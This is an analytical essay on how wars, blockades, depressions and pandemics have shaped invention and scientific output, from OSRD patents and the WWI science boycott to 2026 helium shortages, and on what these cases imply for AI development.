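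To get closer to a national result, the authors compared the United States with Britain and France, field by field, before and after the war. In the fields where OSRD had funded the largest share of patents, American patenting was over 40% higher after the war relative to the other two countries. The comparison helps rule out a worldwide boom in electronics as the explanation, since that would have raised British and French patenting too. But the calculation removes any overall rise or fall in American patenting, so it again measures shifts between fields rather than growth in the total. Britain and France are also imperfect stand-ins for a United States without wartime research, because Britain had a large radar programme and Germany occupied France for four years.

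There is therefore strong evidence that OSRD changed where Americans invented and in which fields. None of these comparisons shows that the country invented more in total, or how many years earlier any one technology arrived. MIT claimed in its own 1946 history that five years of work had advanced radar by 25 years, but it was not a neutral judge.

### Does defence research displace private research?

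If a government hires engineers whom companies would otherwise have employed, its programmes may only replace private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) studies this using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. A simple correlation would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already expanding. The paper therefore uses changes in defence research predicted from a country's military budget, which depends more on wars and politics than on how well a particular industry is doing.

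Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led firms in the same industry to increase their own research by 5 to 6%. The additional private research raised productivity, and firms in the same industry abroad also did more research. Such benefits to people or fields that a programme did not pay for are called *spillovers*. This study gives better evidence than the OSRD study that military money can add to private research. But most of its data come from ordinary defence budgets in peacetime, when a government is not also conscripting engineers and rationing metal.

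### Scarcity and urgency as guides to invention

A crisis can change what inventors work on even when it does not make them more productive. Economists call this *directed invention*. For example, radar and related radio devices made up 6.6% of OSRD's patents, compared with 0.2% of all American patents between 1933 and 1940.

The American Civil War provides an earlier example of wartime demand encouraging invention. *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Jeffrey Clemens and Parker Rogers, 2020) compares patents for artificial limbs with patents for other medical and mechanical devices. Limb patents rose sharply relative to the others during both the Civil War and the First World War. During the Civil War, the Union government gave veterans a fixed allowance of $75 for a leg or $50 for an arm, and inventors focused more on making limbs cheaply. They did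 not do so in the First World War, when the government bought limbs differently. The way a government pays for a product can therefore influence which qualities inventors try to improve.

W. Walker Hanlon studied how a change in supply affected invention in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015). Before the American Civil War, British mills got more than three-quarters of their cotton from the United States. When the Union blockaded Southern ports, the mills had to use more Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres. British inventors then patented many more machines for preparing and cleaning cotton, the stages at which Indian cotton caused the most trouble. Patents for other textile machinery did not rise in the same way. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when mills had so much more of it. Its relative price recovered once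 the new machines were available, which suggests that they had made it more useful.

The Allied blockade in the First World War cut Germany off from quinine, the standard malaria drug. German chemists therefore spent part of the interwar period looking for substitutes, and one result was atabrine. Gross and Sampat recount that OSRD's medical committee later supported work on more than 14,000 compounds in search of something better. The search produced chloroquine, which came too late for the soldiers but became a major drug after the war. The programme instead met its immediate goal with atabrine, which soldiers took once researchers had established in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

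### Secret patents

The government also stopped some of the inventions it paid for from spreading. In 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order applicants to keep an invention secret, with no patent granted until the office lifted the order. The office issued such orders for about 11,000 applications during the war. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, report that at the height of the war the orders covered more than half of patents in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and in some cases 90%.

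In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross found that firms that received secrecy orders and did not supply the government moved away from patenting in the affected subjects. They could not sell their inventions to civilian customers, whereas government suppliers could still sell secret devices to the armed forces. Other inventors also built less on the secret inventions. The policy kept sensitive technology out of public view, so a wartime government might reasonably accept this harm, but it fell on some of the fields that OSRD was paying to advance. Gross's study shows that secrecy discouraged inventors across whole fields, beyond its effect on single machines such as Colossus.

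### Copying OSRD for AI

Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, note, citing the House Armed Services Committee, that people have invoked the wartime research effort as a model for AI policy. They think OSRD is a better model than the Manhattan Project for a crisis with many separate problems, because it ran dozens of programmes at once and could fund rival approaches to the same problem where speed mattered. They also think the American response to Covid-19 concentrated too much on vaccines and would have benefited from a similar agency to direct research on tests, treatments and hospital practice. This is plausible, though nobody has tried using such an agency in that way.

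They also caution that the model has limits. OSRD had essentially one kind of customer, the armed forces, which could tell it what they needed and then use the results. It could choose among hundreds of firms and dozens of universities, whereas a modern agency would face thousands of firms and nearly 300 research universities. It also drew on existing research by others. James Conant, Bush's deputy, wrote that the time for basic research is before a crisis. In *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), an American Economic Association interview about the patent study, Sampat again warned against generalizing too freely from what was probably the largest shock to federal research funding in American history.

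For OSRD's results to carry over to AI, public money would have to pay for work that companies would not otherwise do. That was easy in 1940, when few firms had any reason to develop microwave radar. In 2025 alone, the biggest cloud-computing companies' capital spending was more than forty times OSRD's entire wartime budget in modern dollars. Much of that spending goes on buildings and chips rather than research, but a new agency of OSRD's size would still add little. The estimate from defence research does not transfer easily either. If a government spent $1 billion on AI research and companies spent $100 billion, the estimate, applied literally, would imply that another $100 million of public money brought in at least $5 billion of private money, which is implausible.

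A government would also need researchers to move into AI from other fields, as OSRD moved physicists from other subjects to radar. The leading AI researchers already work on AI, so a wartime agency would mostly move them between AI projects. It could still recruit from neighbouring fields such as mathematics and physics, or make rival companies share results, and either might speed up the work. Making companies share results would be closer to what OSRD did well as a coordinator.

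Whether directed invention brought AGI closer would depend on what the military wanted. Work on more capable general systems would add to what companies already do, but work on reliable drones or defences against cyberattacks might draw researchers away from general systems. A wartime chip shortage could encourage methods that need less compute, much as the cotton shortage encouraged better cleaning machines. But British mills had plenty of Indian cotton to use instead. AI developers would likewise need a large supply of second-best chips, which they might not have if the war destroyed factories.

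The timing of these gains may matter most. Patenting in the clusters OSRD funded fell back to about its pre-war level after 1945 and took off only in the 1950s. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should therefore give little weight to gains that take a decade to appear, and more to what a crisis programme could deliver during the crisis.

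## Measured losses: productivity, scientific exchange and interrupted research

The OSRD comparisons show which counties and fields gained from wartime research money, but not whether the country as a whole did. Economists usually measure the national effect by productivity, and they disagree about whether the Second World War raised or lowered it in the United States. Other researchers have tracked the publications and patents of scientists and inventors through wars, purges, bank failures and pandemics. They mostly find losses, some gone within a few years and others lasting decades.

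### What total factor productivity measures

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, and economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress. Suppose a factory converts to war work:

- Before: 100 units of output ÷ 100 units of combined input = 1.00
- After: 135 units of output ÷ 150 units of combined input = 0.90

The factory makes 35% more than before, but its total factor productivity (TFP) has fallen by 10%. In the same way, a country can build many more ships and aircraft while its productivity falls, because its use of workers, hours and machines grows faster than its output.

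### Gordon's economic miracle

In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon called World War II "perhaps the most important contributor" to the unusually fast productivity growth of the mid-twentieth century. His case rests on *learning by doing*, in which workers need fewer hours for each ship or airframe as they build more of them. The yards that built Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighters, became much faster with practice. Gordon argued that the rest of manufacturing improved in the same way, since nearly every part of it had made military equipment or components. He thought the gains were permanent because people do not forget what they have learned, and firms with more orders than they could fill after the war had good reason to use it.

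Gordon's figures fit this account. He put TFP growth at about 3.4% a year in the 1940s, compared with 1.8% in the 1930s. The economic historian Alexander Field has disputed such claims since *The Impact of the Second World War on U.S. Productivity Growth* (2008), and much of his disagreement with Gordon is about which years to compare. Measured productivity drops in a slump, partly because firms keep factories and equipment they are not fully using, so economists try to compare years when business was similarly good. Gordon measured growth between census years, but almost 15% of American workers were unemployed in 1940, so starting there counts ordinary recovery as technical progress.

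Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, measured from 1941 to 1948 instead. Unemployment was just under 10% in 1941 and 3.8% in 1948. Only about 5% of U.S. military spending for 1940 to 1945 came before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The table gives both men's estimates of annual TFP growth for the whole economy.

| Estimate | Depression years | War years |
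|---|---|---|
| Gordon, between census years | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Field, 1929–41 and 1941–48 | 2.80% | 2.63% |
| Field, adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | 3.29% | 1.80% |
| Field, also using Gordon's measures of capital | 2.81% | 1.69% |

Changing the dates removes the large wartime advantage Gordon found but leaves the two periods nearly level. The reversal comes from Field's adjustment for unemployment, which uses a pattern he estimated from over a century of data: each percentage-point fall in unemployment adds about one point to TFP growth. Someone who doubts that pattern could reasonably conclude that the two periods were about equal. Nintil, reviewing the dispute in 2019, gave an 80% chance that Field was broadly right.

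### The fall in manufacturing

Any lasting lessons American industry learned from war production should be easiest to find in manufacturing. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, reports that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year over those seven years, including declines of 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. These rates put manufacturing productivity nearly a fifth below its 1941 level at the end of the war and about 9% below it in 1948, so roughly half the loss had been recovered after three years of peace. Between 1929 and 1941, by contrast, manufacturing TFP had grown by about 3% a year.

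The calculation subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output, giving labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3. With Field's annual growth rates for 1941 to 1948, it runs:

TFP growth = 1.98 (output) − 0.7 × 1.94 (labour) − 0.3 × 6.75 (capital) = −1.40

Field's 2018 paper had put the fall in manufacturing TFP at only 0.55% a year. Nearly all the difference between that and his 2025 estimate comes from government-owned factories and machines, which the earlier paper left out. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) adds the government's investment in them and subtracts what it retired. Field also reports that the government sold many of these plants for a fraction of their cost because they were poorly suited to peacetime production. If those prices reflected what the plants could usefully do in 1948, the 2025 estimate overstates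 the growth of capital and therefore the fall in productivity. Field thinks his capital figures more likely understate the growth, since the newer stock contained more short-lived equipment. Manufacturing TFP probably fell by between 0.5% and 1.5% a year. Output per hour of work, which can be measured without estimating capital, hardly grew between 1941 and 1948, after rising 3.2% a year from 1929 to 1941.

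The figures for the war years are much less reliable. In 1944 about 40% of manufacturing went into munitions, which had no ordinary market price. A B-29 bomber, for example, cost about three times as much as a B-24. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, a factory that switched to B-29s and built the same number tripled its output, but if it was worth two, output only doubled and the rest of the cost increase was inflation. Nobody can tell which is right, because the government was the only buyer. Commerce Department economists at the time assumed that munitions prices were flat. Field applies price indexes for consumer goods, which may not suit bombers, so his 5.1% deserves less confidence than his comparison of two mostly civilian years.

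### Why practice did not make industry more productive

Field blames the fall partly on sudden changes in what factories made. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats Field's comparison with the Ford Motor Company's switch from the Model T to the Model A. Ford built about 1.55 million cars in 1926 but 400,000 in 1927, when it had to refit its production line. Much of American industry made a similar change in 1942 and then had to change back. Transport equipment other than cars made up 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7% in 1944 and 2.7% in 1948.

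Shortages did further damage. Japan cut off most supplies of natural rubber, and German submarines threatened the tankers that carried oil to the north-east. Manufacturers who feared running out of materials hoarded them, which can leave other factories idle because they lack a part. The armed forces also kept changing their designs. Ford and other mass producers eventually refused to keep interrupting production, so thousands of new aircraft flew straight from the factory to modification centres, where mechanics replaced equipment.

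Field accepts that workers learned to build particular ships and aircraft much faster, but objects that the country soon stopped making those products. Factories built 18,482 B-24s during the war, whereas the B-52, the main American heavy bomber of the following decades, had a total run of 742. Eighteen shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, and no shipyard has since needed the skill of building so many identical freighters so quickly. Mass production relied on single-purpose machine tools, most of which firms scrapped when the war ended. The designs were also largely pre-war, since engineers had finished work on every widely used American warplane before Pearl Harbor.

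The lasting gains were more modest. Field thinks manufacturers learned something about building aircraft in general, but almost nothing that helped them make cars or refrigerators. Productivity rose in wholesale and retail trade, railways and utilities, which could get little new equipment during the war. Their managers had to do more with what they already owned, and some of their methods apparently lasted.

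### What the 2025 symposium added

A group of economic historians discussed Field's book at a 2023 conference and published their comments in 2025. None of them defended the idea of a production miracle. The introduction to the comments, *Economics of the Second World War*, suggests that the American productivity decline was probably not an anomaly, and Vincent Geloso provided supporting data from Canada. Field also cites evidence from other wars and military build-ups. A 1946 government study found that output per hour in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914. Two economists who pooled data from the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era build-ups found that each shock to defence spending at first reduced manufacturing productivity.

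Rockoff accepts that productivity fell but wonders whether the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund them. He tested the idea against the patent record of his father, the chief chemist of a small rubber company. His father averaged 0.8 successful patent filings a year from 1934 to 1941, 0.5 during the war and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff found nothing in the later patents that came from specific wartime lessons, and he thinks the growth of the company's laboratories probably explains most of the increase. But he remembers his father talking proudly about his war work. One chemist's record cannot settle the question. Field replies that victory may also have made American leaders confident enough to blunder into Vietnam.

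Gordon did not take part. Field reports that Gordon "remains a skeptic" but does not say why, and answers the doubts about prices that he thinks a critic might have. In their published work, the two still disagree about which years to compare and whether wartime skills carried over to other products. David Mitch writes in *Comments on Alexander Field* that the war's effect on corporate and federal research needs more study, a separate gap that matters most for computing.

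### How computing could advance while productivity fell

TFP weights each product by its monetary value, and the total value of electronic computers made in the 1940s was almost nothing. The Army paid less than half a million dollars for ENIAC, while the country spent $45 billion on aircraft during the war. If an industry that accounts for a thousandth of manufacturing output doubles its productivity in a year, it adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to manufacturing TFP growth. Radar was a much bigger industry, but it was still a small part of manufacturing output.

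Field's comparison also ends in 1948, before companies sold computers commercially. Much of the later benefit went to banks, airlines and insurers, so manufacturing figures would miss it even over a longer period. Nintil, which is generally sceptical of wartime progress, accepts that the falling cost of computation may be a real break in trend around the war. But it also warns that anyone who checks enough technologies will find one that happened to improve at the right moment.

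Field is less convincing about nuclear power. He thinks it would probably have arrived without the war, and notes that Fermi's team produced a chain reaction within a year of Pearl Harbor. But that team was working for the bomb programme, so its speed is better evidence for the effect of wartime funding than for his claim. He is more convincing about television sets, which manufacturers had introduced commercially in 1939. The government banned their production from April 1942 to August 1945, which delayed large-scale sales by at least six years.

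His larger claim, that the war was a detour for American industry, rests on the doubtful assumption that the fast progress of the 1930s would have continued in peacetime. Manufacturing TFP grew by 5.1% a year in the 1920s, about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, and only 1.5% a year from 1949 to 1973. Growth was already slowing before the war, and the figures cannot show how much of the later slowdown the war caused.

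A future war could likewise speed up work on AI while making the rest of the economy less productive. AI developers would still depend on that economy for chips, buildings and electricity, and their suppliers could face the same shortages and sudden changes in what they have to produce.

### Scientists cut off from each other

Productivity figures are a poor measure of research itself. The loss to research is better documented for the First World War, which split scientists into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. German scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allied side lost contact with many of the best people in those fields.

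Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on incoming journals to measure how World War I disrupted scientific exchange. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1923 it still took 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature*, which did not have to cross enemy lines, rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

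These contacts did not resume after the war because Allied scientists organised a boycott of their former enemies. They barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half of those in 1924 and 1925. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 but none in 1920 or 1924. The boycott officially ended in June 1926, more than seven years after the fighting ended, and by 1927 the German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war.

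In papers from 160 leading journals, the share of references to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to work from the scientists' own country. The scientists apparently did not know about the new work, since references to the enemy's pre-war research showed no such fall. If they had refused to cite the enemy out of patriotism, they should have stopped citing its older papers too.

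Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on the best research from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on foreign work also produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination and coined fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The losses were largest among the most productive scientists.

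The war disrupted research in many other ways, but several checks make these less likely to explain the result. It holds when the comparison allows for separate shocks to each field within each camp, and when it leaves out chemists, whom governments recruited to make poison gas. Obituaries show no extra deaths among the scientists who had relied on foreign research. Still, the study compares groups, so it has the same weakness as the OSRD study. If editors filled the space in their journals with papers by biologists, the gap between the groups would exaggerate the loss to science as a whole.

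The internet has made papers much easier to get than they were in 1917. A similar interruption to AI research would therefore be caused less by slow mail than by governments or companies withholding results. The boycott shows that such decisions can remain in force for years after a war ends.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger, who also co-wrote the First World War study, compared how losing scientists and losing buildings or equipment affected German university departments. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, with some departments losing several and others none. Allied bombs later damaged some departments and spared others. Waldinger found that losing 10% of its human capital reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varies, and that this loss persisted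 in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered.

Dismissing outstanding scientists did particular harm. The measured loss is to German departments and not necessarily to the world, because it excludes what the dismissed scientists achieved after they moved abroad. The finding also comes from a period when most research needed less expensive equipment than it does now.

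More recent evidence qualifies the claim that equipment matters little. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding any that caused casualties. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a similar scientist elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average after the accidents and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later.

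The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, specimens and specially bred animals. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in January 2002 caused about $4 million in damage to two laboratories. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. Some of those with old laboratories became more productive, presumably because the new equipment was better.

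These results fit Waldinger's. A bombed department could rebuild, buy instruments and hire new people, so its total output could recover even if that of some members never did. The accidents also make the distinction between people and equipment less clear, because a home-made instrument or a strain of mice represents years of someone's work.

### Inventors in the Great Depression

A depression can take away the money that inventors live on. In the 1920s, about 70% of American patents came from independent inventors, who worked outside established firms. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, compared counties where many banks suspended business in the early 1930s with counties where few did. Independent inventors' patents fell by 13% more in the harder-hit areas, and the gap lasted for 70 years.

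Large firms in the same places patented more. The increase was greatest among young and inexperienced inventors, who had suffered most when working alone, which suggests that firms hired many of them. Research continued, but more of it took place inside large firms, and the patents that disappeared were disproportionately of low quality. This helps explain how the Depression could ruin so many inventors and still coincide with the fast productivity growth that Field found.

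The loss of finance seems to have mattered more than the wider slump. The effect appears in counties with many bank suspensions, but not in those with especially steep falls in retail sales or employment. Babina and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes are hard to separate in the 1930s. If they are right, a depression before AGI would most harm new AI companies that depend on outside investors, and would leave more of the work to firms that can fund it from their own profits.

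### Two pandemics

When influenza spread through the United States in the autumn of 1918, city governments closed schools and banned public gatherings, some for much longer than others. Berkes, Deschenes and colleagues (2025), in *Lockdowns and Innovation*, used these differences to test whether keeping people apart reduced invention. They looked at patents from 50 large cities, which had 21% of the population and 39% of patent filings, according to Adhikari's summary, *Lockdowns and innovation*. Patenting did not fall in cities with longer restrictions relative to those with shorter ones.

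The finding is reassuring about short local restrictions, but it does not measure the harm from the disease, which struck every city. The pandemic was also over by April 1919, so inventors did not have to work apart for long.

COVID-19 lasted longer, and its effects were harder to see. For *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (2021), Gao, Yin and colleagues surveyed American and European scientists in April 2020 and January 2021. Physics World reports 4,535 and 6,982 replies. By the second survey, scientists were working nearly as many hours on research as before the pandemic, but those who did not study COVID-19 had started 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. The share who started none tripled from 9%, according to The Publication Plan's *Long COVID* (2022).

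Scientists had kept publishing by writing up old results and reviving earlier projects. A count of papers in 2021 would therefore not have shown the damage, which would appear only when the missing projects should have produced results. The surveys ended too early to show whether scientists later made up for the lost projects. Gao and colleagues caution that their results are correlations and do not establish what caused the decline.

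Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* describes an earlier survey, which found that research time fell most in fields that need laboratories, such as biochemistry, and least in fields like mathematics. Scientists with children under five lost more time than comparable colleagues. Scientists in fields related to COVID-19 reported working longer hours, and Operation Warp Speed later hurried vaccines through trials. The pandemic therefore sped up one branch of research while others put off new work. Much AI research can be done anywhere with an internet connection, so a pandemic would probably affect it more like mathematics than biochemistry, provided the data centres kept running.

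### Ukrainian science since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has caused several of these losses at once. Ganguli and Waldinger estimated in *War and Science in Ukraine* (2023) that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10% fewer papers. The war had damaged 22% of the top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Joint work with Russian scientists had fallen by more than 40%.

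The 10% drop is an early figure, which may explain why it looks small for a country under bombardment. Many of the papers published in the first year or so must have reported research done before the invasion, as happened during COVID-19. The German evidence suggests that Ukraine's recovery will depend heavily on the scientists who left. If they return, or keep working with colleagues in Ukraine, the country may recover faster than the German departments did after the dismissals, which were meant to be permanent.

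### Which losses last

The studies use different measures, so nobody can rank the losses by size. Their durations are easier to compare.

| Disruption | Estimated loss | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| US war production | Manufacturing TFP down nearly a fifth by 1945 | About half gone by 1948 |
| First World War and boycott | About 30% fewer papers by scientists who had relied on enemy research | Contacts returned to normal from about 1926 |
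| Dismissals in Nazi Germany | 0.2 standard deviations for each 10% of human capital | Persisted in the long run |
| Bombing of German universities | 0.05 standard deviations for each 10% of physical capital | Temporary |
| Laboratory accidents | 16% fewer papers | Over 20 years; about two where scientists lost only standard equipment |
| Bank suspensions in the Depression | 13% greater fall in independent inventors' patents | 70 years |
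| City restrictions in 1918 | No relative fall in patents | None |
| COVID-19 | 36% fewer new projects outside COVID-19 research | Unknown after January 2021 |
| War in Ukraine | About 10% fewer papers by 2023 | Still under way |

The losses that lasted for decades were of things nobody could buy, such as experienced colleagues, home-made research materials or a local network of inventors and backers. Science recovered more quickly from damage to buildings and standard instruments. Lost contacts were an intermediate case. Scientists could resume them as soon as their governments and colleagues allowed it, but in the 1920s that took years.

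In Waldinger's study, losing a given share of scientists reduced output four times as much as losing the same share of equipment, and the effect lasted longer. But wars seldom cause both losses in equal proportion. If a war wrecked half of a country's laboratories and drove out a tenth of its scientists, then by simple extrapolation the lost laboratories would reduce output by 0.25 standard deviations and the lost scientists by 0.2. The loss of laboratories would matter slightly more at first, but once the country had rebuilt them, only the loss of scientists would still reduce output.

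That recovery depends on a supply of new equipment. AI chips are standard products, so a developer who lost a data centre in peacetime could order more. If a war also stopped the few factories able to make them, the developer might wait years. Trained models and datasets, like the strains of mice at Santa Cruz, take a long time to create, but a developer can keep copies of them in another country.

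## AI during the wars and supply shocks of 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, a pandemic and two wars have disrupted the supply of chips or of the gases that chipmakers need, while companies have trained AI models on more and more compute. An investment boom paid for that growth and could have hidden much damage from these disruptions.

### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

When COVID-19 closed car showrooms in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers gave the spare capacity to manufacturers of laptops, games consoles and other electronics, which people stuck at home were buying in large numbers. Car sales then recovered sooner than the industry had planned for. Chip factories take years to build and chips take months to make, so carmakers had to wait, and in 2021 they built millions fewer vehicles than they had intended. Consumers also struggled to find graphics cards, which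 are similar to the processors most AI laboratories use to train their models. The shortage eased during 2022 and 2023, sooner for some chips than for others.

The compute used to train large AI models kept growing. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. By these figures, training compute rose more than sixtyfold in under three years, despite shortages for most of that time.

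The most likely reason is that the shortage was worst for cheap chips made on older production lines. Carmakers use hundreds of these chips in every vehicle. AI laboratories wanted the newest chips, and still in small quantities. Google, for example, trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own processors. Large cloud companies also had long-standing contracts with chipmakers and could outbid almost anyone.

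Some progress did not depend on new chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Over the whole period, better data made a given amount of compute 12 times as effective, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as effective. A chip shortage does little to stop people from cleaning up text. But these totals span the years from before the pandemic to after it, so they cannot show whether progress was slow in 2020 or 2021. AI might have advanced even faster without the shortage, and there is no unaffected group of laboratories for comparison.

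### Jamming and drone guidance in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused another scare about chip supply. By most estimates, two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, a gas used in the lasers that print circuits. Both stopped work within weeks. Neon prices rose steeply, but chipmakers used their stocks, recycled more gas and bought from other suppliers, and production continued.

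The war affected AI more through military demand. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching video from its camera, and an enemy can jam both signals. The last few hundred metres are the hardest because the drone flies low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and gets closer to any jammers protecting the target. Engineers on both sides therefore worked on drones that could finish the flight on their own.

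1. The pilot picks out a target on the screen while the link still works.
2. A small computer on the drone records what the target looks like.
3. In each new video frame, the computer finds the target again and measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture.
4. The computer steers to bring the target back to the centre, and continues to do so if the link fails.

When satellite navigation is jammed, a related method guides the drone by comparing the ground below with stored images. Tech Brew's survey of AI in recent wars also gives drone navigation as the technology's use in Ukraine. The war also supplied training data for software that learns to recognise a half-hidden tank from thousands of examples. One Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered about two million hours of drone video by late 2024, according to its founder.

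Jamming directed invention at a specific problem, as the cotton blockade did in British mills, and engineers solved it, probably years before a peacetime army would have paid for the work. From 2024 both armies also flew large numbers of drones that avoid radio jamming without AI, because they receive the pilot's commands through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them.

The war in Ukraine sped up the development of narrow military systems, but there is no good evidence that it brought AGI closer. Guidance programs had to do one job on a cheap, low-power chip, while the leading AI developers were training very large models to handle almost any text. Video of armoured vehicles does little to teach a model mathematics or programming. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after the invasion, and the commercial rush that followed had no obvious connection to the fighting.

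### Helium from Ras Laffan

Helium is mostly a by-product of natural gas, and the Ras Laffan complex in Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Qatar stopped producing helium in March after Iranian strikes (CBS News, *It's not just oil*). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. Qatar expected full recovery to take at least three years, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026). Some production and shipping resumed in the second half of the year, but far below the pre-war level. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the lost supply at about 30% of the world total.

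Chipmakers had reason to worry because they use helium for etching and to cool the machines that print the finest circuits. Surya Iyer, president of the chipmaker Polar, told Cailian Press that 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium and that all the equipment would have to stop without it. Taiwan, where most of the leading AI chips are made, was especially exposed. It got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

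Other governments then made the shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, noted that Intel's CEO had already called helium an overlooked bottleneck.

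Ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output, despite fears of lost production. The best evidence for AI chips comes from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of them. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, executives said the company had several helium suppliers and a safety stock. They expected no near-term effect on operations but warned that higher gas and chemical prices might reduce profits.

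By autumn even that was hard to see in TSMC's results. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the record profit to demand for AI. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가* (Park, 2026), a Korean report on the same results, puts July-to-September revenue at $46.7 billion. That was 30% more than in the first quarter, two months of which came before the war. TSMC kept 66.4% of revenue after production costs, compared with 66.2% in the first quarter. That share had dipped since the spring, but Focus Taiwan attributes the dip to the still-high cost of making the company's new 2-nanometre chips.

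Revenue can rise because prices do, so these figures do not measure chip output. TSMC's spending plans are a useful check. In January, before the war, it planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. In April, seven weeks into the war, it expected to spend near the top of that range because customers wanted more AI chips than it could make. Buying more machines would have made little sense if helium had become the main limit on output.

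Chipmakers escaped partly because they could pay more for helium. Rich Brooke, a former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide, told Cailian Press that the spot price had tripled. TSMC's production costs are about a third of its revenue. If helium made up 1% of those costs, tripling its price would raise them by 2% and reduce the company's margin by only about 0.7 percentage points. A hospital or university laboratory would find the increase much harder to afford.

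By July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American exports rose by 70% after the war began. This supply may not last, since by October some suppliers were selling gas from underground reserves. That month the US Energy Department declared helium a critical material, which makes more federal finance available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

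### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The war also damaged data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) counts all three as struck, but Amazon, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), distinguished the two direct hits from the nearby strike. The attacks damaged the structures and cut power.

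Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can move their work if one zone fails. The Iranian drone strikes took two of AWS's three Emirati zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article also cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Separate zones protect customers well against a fire or a power cut, but less well against an enemy who can attack several sites on the same day.

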